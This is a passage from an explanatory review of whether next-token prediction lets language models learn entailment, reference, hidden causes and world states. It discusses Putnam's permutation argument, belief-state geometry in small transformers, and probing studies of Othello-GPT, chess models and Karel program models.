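The first two terms compare saying y with stopping for someone who has just said x, and the last two do the same for someone who has just said y. If x entails y, the listener learns nothing new from y in either case, so the only difference between saying y and stopping is the effort of saying it. If that effort makes y twenty times less likely than stopping after x, it does the same after y, and the terms cancel.

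According to an erratum that Merrill and colleagues cite, the test can give false positives for these speakers, because the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x. The exact equivalence proved for the random truthful speakers does not carry over without assuming that such pairs are rare.

A perfect predictor has the required probabilities by definition, but estimating them by counting sentences takes an enormous amount of text. If a writer has about 20 equally likely candidates for each word, the number of training sentences needed grows in proportion to 21^(k+1), where k is the length of the sentences being compared. Comparing four-word sentences takes about 10^10 training sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. Comparing ten-word sentences takes about 10^17, ten million times as many.

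A language model might need less text, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. In an experiment on a toy language with only three possible situations, a model that predicted each sentence from just the two before it separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model can predict ordinary text very well and still estimate p(yy) badly.

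### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues applied the test to twelve models in 2024, from GPT-2, with 117 million adjustable settings, to Llama 2, with 70 billion. They used four large collections of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, plus smaller sets they built to test particular constructions. They graded how well the score separated entailed pairs from others, with 50 being chance and 100 being perfect.

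On the four large collections, the score separated the pairs well above chance and better than a baseline based on sentence length, but entailed pairs had higher scores, whereas the theory predicts lower ones. Models that were better at predicting text generally did better on the reversed test. When Merrill and colleagues followed one model through its training, its performance on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens. They also fitted a simple classifier using only the four log probabilities, and its weights broadly matched the reversed test.

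The results were more mixed for particular constructions. The reversed test worked better for passives, such as inferring "Mia was seen" from "Olivia saw Mia". The original test worked better for sentences joined by "and" or "or", and number sentences also mostly followed the original pattern. The number sentences included the inference from "At least two of the crops failed" to "At least one of the crops failed", which has the same form as the one about John's cats.

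To find out why the direction was reversed, Merrill and colleagues measured how often people write sentences that follow from what they have just written. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, used two automatic classifiers to find runs where the sixth sentence followed from the first five, and removed the classifiers' errors by hand. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the previous five, depending on the source. They estimate that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer insisting that the fruit in his beer was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a remark that some oysters were disappointing after a list of complaints about them.

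Repetition alone did not explain the reversal. If people repeat themselves in case a listener missed something, a modified test in which x appears several times should restore the original direction, but it did not. Merrill and colleagues think people's habit of explaining things is a more promising answer. A conclusion is easier to process after the reasons for it, so people may often say x to lead up to y. This could raise the score for entailed pairs, but the account doesn't yet predict which constructions will follow the original test. They also acknowledge that the models may misestimate the probabilities, for instance because such networks tend to copy earlier text.

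Because the test works backwards, it is poor support for the theory that produced it. The results are better evidence for the weaker claim that a model's probabilities contain information about entailment. But a sentence that follows from another often shares words with it, which could also explain the results, and a comparison with sentence length does not rule this out. The passives are stronger evidence because "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" both share a name and a verb with "Olivia saw Mia", but only the first follows from it.

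### Swapping what words refer to

A more general theorem from the 2022 work gives a condition under which a perfect predictor's probabilities determine a relation between meanings. Whenever two ways of assigning meanings to sentences differ in that relation, some text must be more probable under one than the other. Speakers do not have to follow Grice's principles, as long as the relation affects what they say. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for working out the relation, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

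Reference does not seem to meet this condition. In the example of John's cats, suppose that "cat" had meant dog all along and that John had 0, 1, 2 or 3 dogs with equal probability. Every text would have the same probability as before. Adding texts which say that cats purr and dogs bark would not settle what "cat" refers to if the philosopher Hilary Putnam was right. He argued, most famously in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, that one can change what all the words refer to at once and leave every true sentence true.

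His permutation argument can be illustrated with a world containing only a cat called Lola, a dog called Rex and a mat, where Lola is asleep on the mat. Suppose "Lola" now refers to Rex, "Rex" refers to the mat, and "the mat" refers to Lola. The other words change to match, so "is a cat" applies only to Rex, and "is asleep on" holds only between Rex and Lola. "Lola is asleep on the mat" is now about Rex and Lola, and it is still true. "Rex is a cat" is still false, because "Rex" now refers to the mat and "is a cat" applies only to the dog. Since simple sentences keep their truth values, so do sentences built from them with "not", "and" or "every". Adding sentences about purring doesn't rule out this reinterpretation, because it also changes what "purrs" applies to.

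Putnam also showed how to change what words refer to while preserving the truth of sentences in every possible situation, not only the actual one. In his best-known example, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as before, although in the actual one "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Such a swap also preserves entailments. If what people write depends only on which sentences are true in which situations, how informative they are and how much effort they take, the swap leaves the probability of every text unchanged. A perfect predictor could then learn all the relations among sentences without learning which things the words refer to.

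Merrill and colleagues accepted a similar limit in 2021. They wrote that if meaning consists in identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding cannot understand it in any direct sense. Their definition of emulation requires only that representations match where values match. But Putnam's argument was about human language. If the truth of whole sentences doesn't fix what a machine's words refer to, the same holds for a person's words, and many philosophers reply that causal contact with things fixes what words refer to. Søgaard suggests matching word vectors to representations of pictures, but this isn't a counterexample, because the pictures are a second source of data.

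### Identifying hidden variables

Statisticians call the hidden, or latent, part of a model identifiable if different settings of it always produce different data. The weather was not identifiable from the diarist's mentions of an umbrella, because one observed frequency could not determine three unknown numbers: how often it rained, how often she mentioned an umbrella when it did, and how often she mentioned one when it didn't.

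More observations can solve this problem. Suppose an entry may also mention puddles and sunglasses, and that in a given kind of weather each of the three mentions is independent of the others. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of mentions add up to one, so they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how often it rains, and how often each of the three words appears in each kind of weather. If the weather affects all three words and both kinds occur, the frequencies determine all seven unknowns, except for which kind of weather is the rainy one. As with Putnam's swap, the structure can be recovered without its labels. The result also depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the diarist writes very short entries when she is tired, the three mentions will rise and fall together regardless of the weather, and the calculation may wrongly attribute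 part of this effect to rain.

Recent work asks the same question about networks that predict the next token. Many of these networks end with a step that compares two vectors, one for the text so far and one for each candidate token. The network multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and gives higher probability to tokens with a higher total. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, analysed what accurate prediction implies about these vectors. Let D be the squared distance between two tokens' vectors, and let Γ measure how different their contexts are, from 0 for identical distributions of contexts to 1 for no overlap. If prediction is perfect, and certain regularity conditions hold, then

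1 − exp(−b²D/8) ≤ Γ ≤ 1 − exp(−B²D/8)

where b and B are positive constants that depend on the model. Tokens that occur in similar contexts therefore have vectors that lie close together, and tokens with identical distributions of contexts have identical vectors. This is a precise version of what Harris proposed about "oculist" and "eye-doctor". When prediction is imperfect, the bounds become looser, especially for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the correlation between distances among the groups' vectors and differences in their contexts was 0.79.

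Two perfect predictors could assign the same probability to every text and still arrange their vectors differently. If an engineer doubles the first number in every text's vector and halves the first number in every token's vector, the products of the text and token vectors stay the same, and so do all the predictions, but the distances between vectors change. Wang concludes that prediction alone narrows the representations to a family of equivalent ones, and that choosing among them requires another criterion, such as a preference for representations that a network can build up stably in repeated steps.

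These results concern the contexts of tokens. Other researchers start from the hidden causes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats human-interpretable concepts as latent variables that generate text, and analyses when next-token prediction can recover them. The recovery is again only up to a family of equivalent solutions, and it depends on assumptions about how concepts produce tokens. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses a similar model,

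p(x, y) = Σ p(z) p(x | z) p(y | z), summed over all z

where x is the text so far, y is the next token and z is a combination of concepts. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. For each concept, there is a log probability that it applies, given the text so far, such as the log probability that the diarist is writing on a rainy day. The proposed method treats a network's internal vector as a linear mixture of these log probabilities and tries to separate them. If that is right, a simple probe could recover the network's estimate for each concept.

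However, the equation makes the strong assumption that once z is known, the text so far doesn't help predict the next token. This is plausible for a diary entry if z covers the weather, the diarist's mood and her subject, but much less plausible when she copies a telephone number for the second time, because the next digit depends on the exact digits she wrote before. To satisfy the equation, z would have to include the number itself, which is part of the text and not a concept behind it.

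## Why would predicting tokens lead a network to track hidden causes?

Many researchers think that training a real network to predict text well pushes it towards modelling whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He accepted that prediction is statistical, but thought that compressing the statistics requires understanding what creates them, including people's thoughts and feelings.

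Patel later put a similar view to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. In the conversation, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton said that mimicking people's words "is not really to build a model of the world at all". In his view, a language model copies people, who do have models of the world. He argued that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that an unexpected event does not make it change.

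These claims conflict less than they seem to. What people say about the weather depends partly on the weather, so a system that copies them can do it better by estimating the weather. Sutton's point about unexpected events holds for a network's settings, which normally stay fixed after training. But the argument for hidden causes is about the network's internal activity, which changes with every token it reads.

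### Averaging over hidden states

Suppose a writer is in one of two moods, S or R, and writes only the letters "a" and "b". She writes "a" with probability 0.8 in mood S and 0.3 in mood R. Between letters, she switches moods with probability 0.1. A reader sees the letters but not the moods, and initially considers the two moods equally likely.

If the first letter is "a", Bayes' rule gives the probability that she was in S when she wrote it:

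(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

She may have switched since then, so the probability that she is in S for the next letter is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. The reader does not have to decide which mood she is in. The best prediction averages over both:

p(next letter is a) = 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641

The same steps work for any text.

| Letters so far | Belief in S when she wrote the last letter | Belief in S for the next letter | Probability that the next letter is "a" |
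|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| b | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.439 |
| aa | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| ab | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| ba | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| bb | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.390 |

The texts "ab" and "ba" contain the same letters but lead to different predictions, because the latest letter is better evidence of her present mood. In general,

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(s | text so far) p(next token | s), summed over all hidden states s

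provided that s includes everything about the past that matters for the next token. Any other set of predictions has a higher average penalty, so training favours changes that bring the network's output closer to these values. Keeping a running belief about the writer's mood, and updating it with each letter, takes one number, far less than a table of every possible text.

### Hidden Markov models

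The moody writer is a hidden Markov model, like the umbrella diaries in Michael's reply to Bender and Koller. To describe such a model, theorists give each token x a table T(x). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a writer in state i writes x and then moves to state j. The table for "a" is

| | to S | to R |
|---|---|---|
| from S | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| from R | 0.03 | 0.27 |

If η is a row of numbers giving the present belief in each state, the belief after seeing x is

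η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the numbers above it. Even odds, (0.5, 0.5), give 0.375 and 0.175. Dividing both by their total of 0.55 gives 0.682 and 0.318, as before.

The mixed-state presentation lists every row, or belief state, that this rule can produce. For each belief state, it gives the probability of each possible next token and the belief state that token would lead to. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that began with the study of how far chaotic systems can be predicted. One of the field's results is that predicting a process can be much more complicated than generating it. For example, a reader can pass through infinitely many beliefs about the writer's mood, even though she needs only two moods to produce her letters.

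A network trained on her letters therefore has to capture in its settings how her moods behave in general, and use its activity to track the evidence about her present mood.

### A fractal in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks contain these belief states. They used small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In a transformer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for the token, called the residual stream.

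Shai and colleagues' first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then outputs the letter belonging to its new state with probability 0.85, and each other letter with probability 0.075. They trained a transformer to predict the next letter without ever giving it the hidden states. The transformer had four layers, represented each token with 64 numbers and read at most ten letters at a time. It was trained for a million steps, each using 64 newly generated sequences.

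A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents even odds. Seeing an A moves every belief towards the first corner, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. B and C do the same for the other two corners. Each new letter repeats the process, so the points that a reader can reach form a fractal, with copies inside copies. Nobody would expect a network to contain that pattern by accident, which made the prediction a demanding one.

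Shai and colleagues ran all possible sequences through the network and recorded its activity before the output step. Then they looked for the linear map

b ≈ Wa + c

that came closest to turning the 64 activity numbers, a, into the three correct probabilities, b. The map has 195 adjustable numbers, against about 59,000 possible sequences of ten letters. Under this map, the network's activity formed a close likeness of the fractal.

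The likeness emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. A map fitted on a random 20% of the data worked nearly as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. These checks make it very unlikely that the regression created the pattern.

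But these results do not show that the network represents the hidden state separately from its next prediction. With the moody writer, the probability of "a" is always 0.3 plus half the belief in S, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. Mess3 has the same property, so a network that represented only the probabilities of A, B and C would contain the same fractal.

### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

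Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which many belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. It repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When a reader knows that the process has just written the first bit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. The reader still has to remember the first bit, because it helps determine the third. A reader who starts without knowing where the process is in its cycle can reach 36 different belief states.

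No single layer of the trained network contained a good linear copy of these beliefs, but all the layers combined did. Distances between beliefs in the network's activity matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for and 1 is perfect. Distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. This is better evidence than the fractal that the network keeps track of something beyond its next prediction. But the regression had more freedom here because it could draw on every layer, and the shuffling test that Shai and colleagues report was for Mess3, not for this process.

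They did not test whether the network uses these beliefs or updates them by anything like Bayes' rule. The rule processes tokens one at a time, whereas a transformer can process a whole text in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) presents a theory of how attention modifies the ideal updating.

Size is another difficulty. The two processes had three and five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that a full belief about a realistic board game, let alone a language, would need more numbers than a network has room for. In a 2026 follow-up, Shai's group trained transformers on sequences shaped by several hidden Markov models at once. According to Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, the networks kept a separate belief about each model, in nearly perpendicular directions of their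 activity. This saves a lot of space, since ten independent two-state causes have 1,024 joint states, but ten separate beliefs need only ten numbers. When causes depend on each other, as rain and wind do, separate beliefs leave out that dependence.

### Why training preserves unneeded information

A network trained to predict the next token may also keep information that only later tokens require. A recurrent network has a clear reason to do this, because it reads one token at a time and carries forward a single list of numbers, and it cannot recover anything left out of that list. It is less obvious why a transformer would do so, since it can look back at earlier tokens and could in principle work out the information later.

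Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can produce features that don't seem to help predict the next token. Training can adjust the activity at a position directly to reduce the error in predicting the next token. It can also adjust that activity to reduce errors several tokens later, because attention carries information forward from that position. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it helps in one place will also run in places where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing.

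In one experiment, each sequence began with ten random tokens and continued with tokens drawn from the most frequent of those ten. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far didn't help predict the next one, but probes still found this information in the network's activity. Rofin and colleagues then blocked pre-caching by stopping later errors from adjusting the activity at earlier positions, and blocked circuit sharing by giving the two parts of the sequence separate settings. With both blocked, the probes did much worse during the random part.

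They then trained small language models on simple children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the average penalty from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with or without it. The models seem to have learned grammar mainly from predicting the next word, and to have relied on pre-caching for something else the stories required.

This supports the intuition that training rewards a network for preparing for tokens beyond the next one, but it is not evidence of planning. In Google's Gemma 2, the features that most influenced later predictions, relative to their influence on the next one, contributed less than other features to a simple forecast of upcoming tokens. Circuit sharing also complicates the use of probes, because a probe can find a hidden cause at a position where the network has no use for it.

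### From toy processes to language models

Small networks trained on artificial letters might behave differently from language models trained on ordinary text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models had probably never seen them. The language models had to work out from the prompt both how each hidden Markov model behaved and which state it was in. Their predictions usually improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and levelled off.

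Linear probes could then recover the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activity that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as accurate when the replacement fitted the text, but got much worse when it corresponded to an unrelated belief. This indicates that the models use the beliefs, which is the kind of evidence Shai and colleagues lacked. However, Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so their results don't show how often language models succeed at this.

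For most combinations of model and process, a simple readout fitted to the middle of the network predicted the letters better than the model's own output did. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) separates two reasons for a poor prediction. The internal activity may have lost information, or the output step may fail to use information that is there. The second problem seems to have held back these models, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant belief.

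These models read strings of letters. Jerpelea's experiment used something closer to ordinary language, English text with a hidden cause. He had a version of Gemma 2 write 400,000 short documents while he added one of eight unrelated directions to its internal activity at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new transformer on the documents alone.

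The best layer of the new network predicted the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. Its most probable direction was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was produced. Jerpelea also trained a control network on documents in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the original documents, the control network reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the new network's success therefore came from recognising how each direction affected the text, and a smaller part from having learned how one direction follows another. In support of this explanation, the two networks did equally well before the first change in each document, where knowing about the ring does not help.

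Experimenters know the values of the hidden causes they plant in artificial data, but they have no list of the causes behind real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar structures in a language model trained on ordinary text, where they might correspond to beliefs about grammatical roles or the type of discourse. Only one candidate had support from both prediction and intervention. The evidence that language models track the hidden causes of natural text in this form is much weaker than the evidence from artificial processes.

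### Causes that make no difference to the text

The argument from optimal prediction also has a limit that better experiments could not remove. A predictor needs to distinguish two past texts only if they lead to different probabilities for future text. Suppose mood R is two moods, grief and boredom. The writer has the same habits in both, and moves between grief and S in the same way as between boredom and S. A reader who cannot tell grief from boredom will then predict the text just as well as one who can.

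*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends belief states to agents that act as well as observe. It states the general result that a process's belief states correspond one to one with the states of the smallest possible optimal predictor, unless the description of the process contains redundant states of this sort. Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect a network to learn beliefs about the states of a minimal one, whichever mechanism produced the text.

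Sutskever's claim is therefore too strong as stated, because good prediction requires keeping track of reality only so far as reality changes the text. Someone who favours the distributional reading can go further and say that a belief state is just a way of sorting past texts by what tends to follow them. In the case of the moody writer, the reader's 0.682 is both a belief about the writer's mood and a summary of the letters so far that is sufficient for predicting the rest.

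### Shortcuts

A simpler method may predict almost optimally. A predictor that ignores the moody writer's earlier letters has an average penalty of 0.688 per letter. The penalty falls to 0.668 if the predictor uses the last letter, 0.660 if it uses the last two, and 0.656 if it uses the last three. Each further letter brings a smaller gain, so a network with limited capacity might do better to store a few recent letters and use the rest of its capacity for something else.

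In the model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely, a version of Qwen, predictions for a typical process were about as accurate as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters. They point out that a shortcut could match this accuracy without computing any belief, so they also relied on probes and interventions. Shortcuts work less well when a hidden state lasts a long time and each token gives little information about it. In Jerpelea's documents, a direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average, and no small group of tokens was enough to identify it reliably.

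### Equal predictions from different networks

As with Wang's token vectors, perfect prediction does not determine how a network represents its beliefs. A hand-built transformer perfectly predicts the process with two random bits and a third that compares them, but it does not represent the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite it as a reason to treat the linear form as a finding about how networks learn, since prediction does not mathematically require it.

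A team in Leipzig compared network architectures in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In one version it must finish at the centre, in another at either of two squares, and in a third it must return to the centre around obstacles. The networks saw the first few moves and predicted the next one.

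In the first version, a walker four squares to the right of its destination with 14 steps left will next go left with probability 0.41, right with probability 0.13, and up or down with probability 0.23 each. A network needs only these four numbers to predict the next move. The walker's position and the number of steps taken contain more information, because together they determine the probabilities of all its future moves.

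The transformers computed position and time first. Their attention step averaged a set of numbers for each move so far, with opposite moves represented by opposite numbers. The average therefore gave the walker's position divided by the number of steps. A linear combination of this position and a measure of time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in activity at that stage. Later layers turned the result into probabilities for the next move. The early stage was nearly the same in networks trained on different versions, and the later stages differed much more.

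The obstacles provided a test like the one with random bits. On three squares, the walker could move only up or down, with the same probabilities, though only one was its destination. The transformers' activity still distinguished the three squares.

The team also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted as well as the transformers. Probes could recover position and time from them too, but this information was mixed in with other activity rather than held in a separate stage. Both kinds of network had to keep track of where the walker was, but only the transformers laid out its position like a map. A researcher who looked for a map in the recurrent networks and found none could wrongly conclude that they had lost track of the walker.

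The grid has no truly hidden state, because the moves reveal exactly where the walker is. The team also tested the network on the same kinds of walk they had used for training, so the results don't show whether it generalises to other kinds. The theory of optimal prediction doesn't settle this either. As *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, describing an ideal predictor's states does not tell us whether or how a trained network will generalise to sequences it has never seen. Two networks that predict every familiar walk equally well may make completely different predictions about a longer one.

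## Do trained networks represent the environment behind their tokens?

With a board game, researchers know the exact situation behind every token, which is rarely true of ordinary text. The record of a game lists only moves, but those moves determine where every piece stands. Researchers can therefore train a network on the moves alone, look for a representation of the board in its activity, and change that representation to see whether the predicted moves also change.

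### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game. The legal moves depend on these colours, but a game record lists only the squares where players put their discs.

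Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares formed a grid or that C4 was next to B4.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

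They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. The best probe with an extra layer was wrong about only 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about at least 25%.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe reported a different state for one square, such as a black disc instead of a white one, but left the record of moves unchanged. They then took the network's most probable moves, as many as there were legal moves on the new board, and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Compared with the new board's legal moves, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

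They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The edited network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network could not have memorized the right answers for these boards during training, so the result is strong evidence that its predictions depended on something like the arrangement of discs.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to see which ones mattered to a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some of the players' strategy. But its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe of this network misclassified 9.4% of squares.

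### "Mine" and "yours"

A probe with an extra layer can do some calculation of its own, so its success leaves doubt about how much the network contributed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works after all if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

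The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers together, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the two colours. It can still find the empty squares, though. Discs cover about half the board on average over a game, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours would be right about 75% of the time.

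The relative labels also suit the task, because the rules are the same for both players and finding a legal move requires knowing which discs are the opponent's, whatever their colour. Li and colleagues had probed for each disc's colour rather than whether it belonged to the player about to move, and so wrongly concluded that the network's representation was essentially nonlinear. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

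The linear form made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They also traced part of the calculation. The network's first attention step collects the squares that players have already used, after which a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Some attention components drew only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's.

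The board did not explain everything the network did. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions at this stage, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several mechanisms for the same task, which is consistent with the later claim that it relies on many local rules.

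The finding extends to other networks, though the environment is still Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned highly similar features of the board. They also report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding.

### Chess and the skill of the players

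Random games are convenient for training, but people do not play or write at random. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results applying their techniques to the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the network had seen too few games. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many.

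The networks read each game one character at a time, in standard notation (such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3), and predicted the next character. The larger one had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

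For each square, linear probes chose among 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the network's activity. The text of the game still implied that the piece was there. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit moved the missing piece.

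An edit that only discouraged moves from that square would produce much of this improvement. But the edited network also sometimes moved other pieces onto the square, as if it were empty, so the proportion of its moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. These moves are good evidence that the edit changed the network's representation of the square, which also affects where other pieces can move. However, the edit was imprecise and made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

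The players' skill is another hidden cause of the moves in human games. The training text did not include the players' Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses, but Karvonen used them to train a probe on the larger network's activity. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. He left out the players in between, which made the task easier.

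Karvonen then averaged the activity over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to obtain a skill vector. Subtracting this vector from the larger network's activity cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3%, but in games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

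A likely explanation is that the network treats the random opening as evidence of weak players and predicts the moves they would make. The probe's results support this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. But no player chose the opening moves, so there was no weak player to detect. The probe's "skill" is an estimate of which kind of player usually produces such a record, and it can be wrong about how a particular record was produced. The estimate still improves prediction, because weak and strong players choose different moves from the same position.

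### Programs for a grid robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied computer code, where Bender and Koller's challenge about Java applies more directly. They used Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Their programs had no loops or conditions and used only five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

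The training text contained 500,000 random programs, each six to ten operations long. Each program followed five starting grids and the grids it produced from them. A network with 350 million parameters learned from scratch to predict this text. When the trained network was given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time. Only about 10% of its programs worked halfway through training, and about 25% three-quarters of the way through, although by then it had largely learned what programs look like.

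A network can write a correct program without representing what the robot does along the way. The training text showed only the first and last grids, so Jin and Rinard probed for the states in between. They tested whether the network's activity as it wrote each operation revealed the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe averaged 63.2% over the three properties, and the most flexible probe averaged 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose together with the share of working programs.

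However, the network might have kept only a list of the operations so far, and a flexible probe could have learned what each operation does and traced the robot's path itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meanings of the operations while keeping the programs and the network's activity the same. In one version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In another, all five operations got new meanings, so that "turn right, move" meant "move, turn left". They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict it. Probes should predict about equally well under any of these meanings if the network kept only a list of operations, but better under the original meanings if it recorded the robot's actual state.

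| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The true meanings gave the highest score with every probe, and Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the network stored only a list. Swapping left and right lowers the scores only slightly, as expected, because the robot's new path is often a mirror image of the old one. The last column, where every meaning was wrong, is more informative. The most flexible probe still scored 76.1% there, so much of that score evidently came from the probe's own learning, and so may some of its 82.3% for the true meanings. The test shows that the network contributed something, but it doesn't measure how much.

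They also tested whether probes could use the network's activity to predict the robot's state after operations the network had not yet written. Two operations ahead, the most flexible probe scored 77.3%, barely above the 75.6% achieved by assuming that the state would not change. One operation ahead, it did worse than that assumption, so these results are only weak evidence that the network plans.

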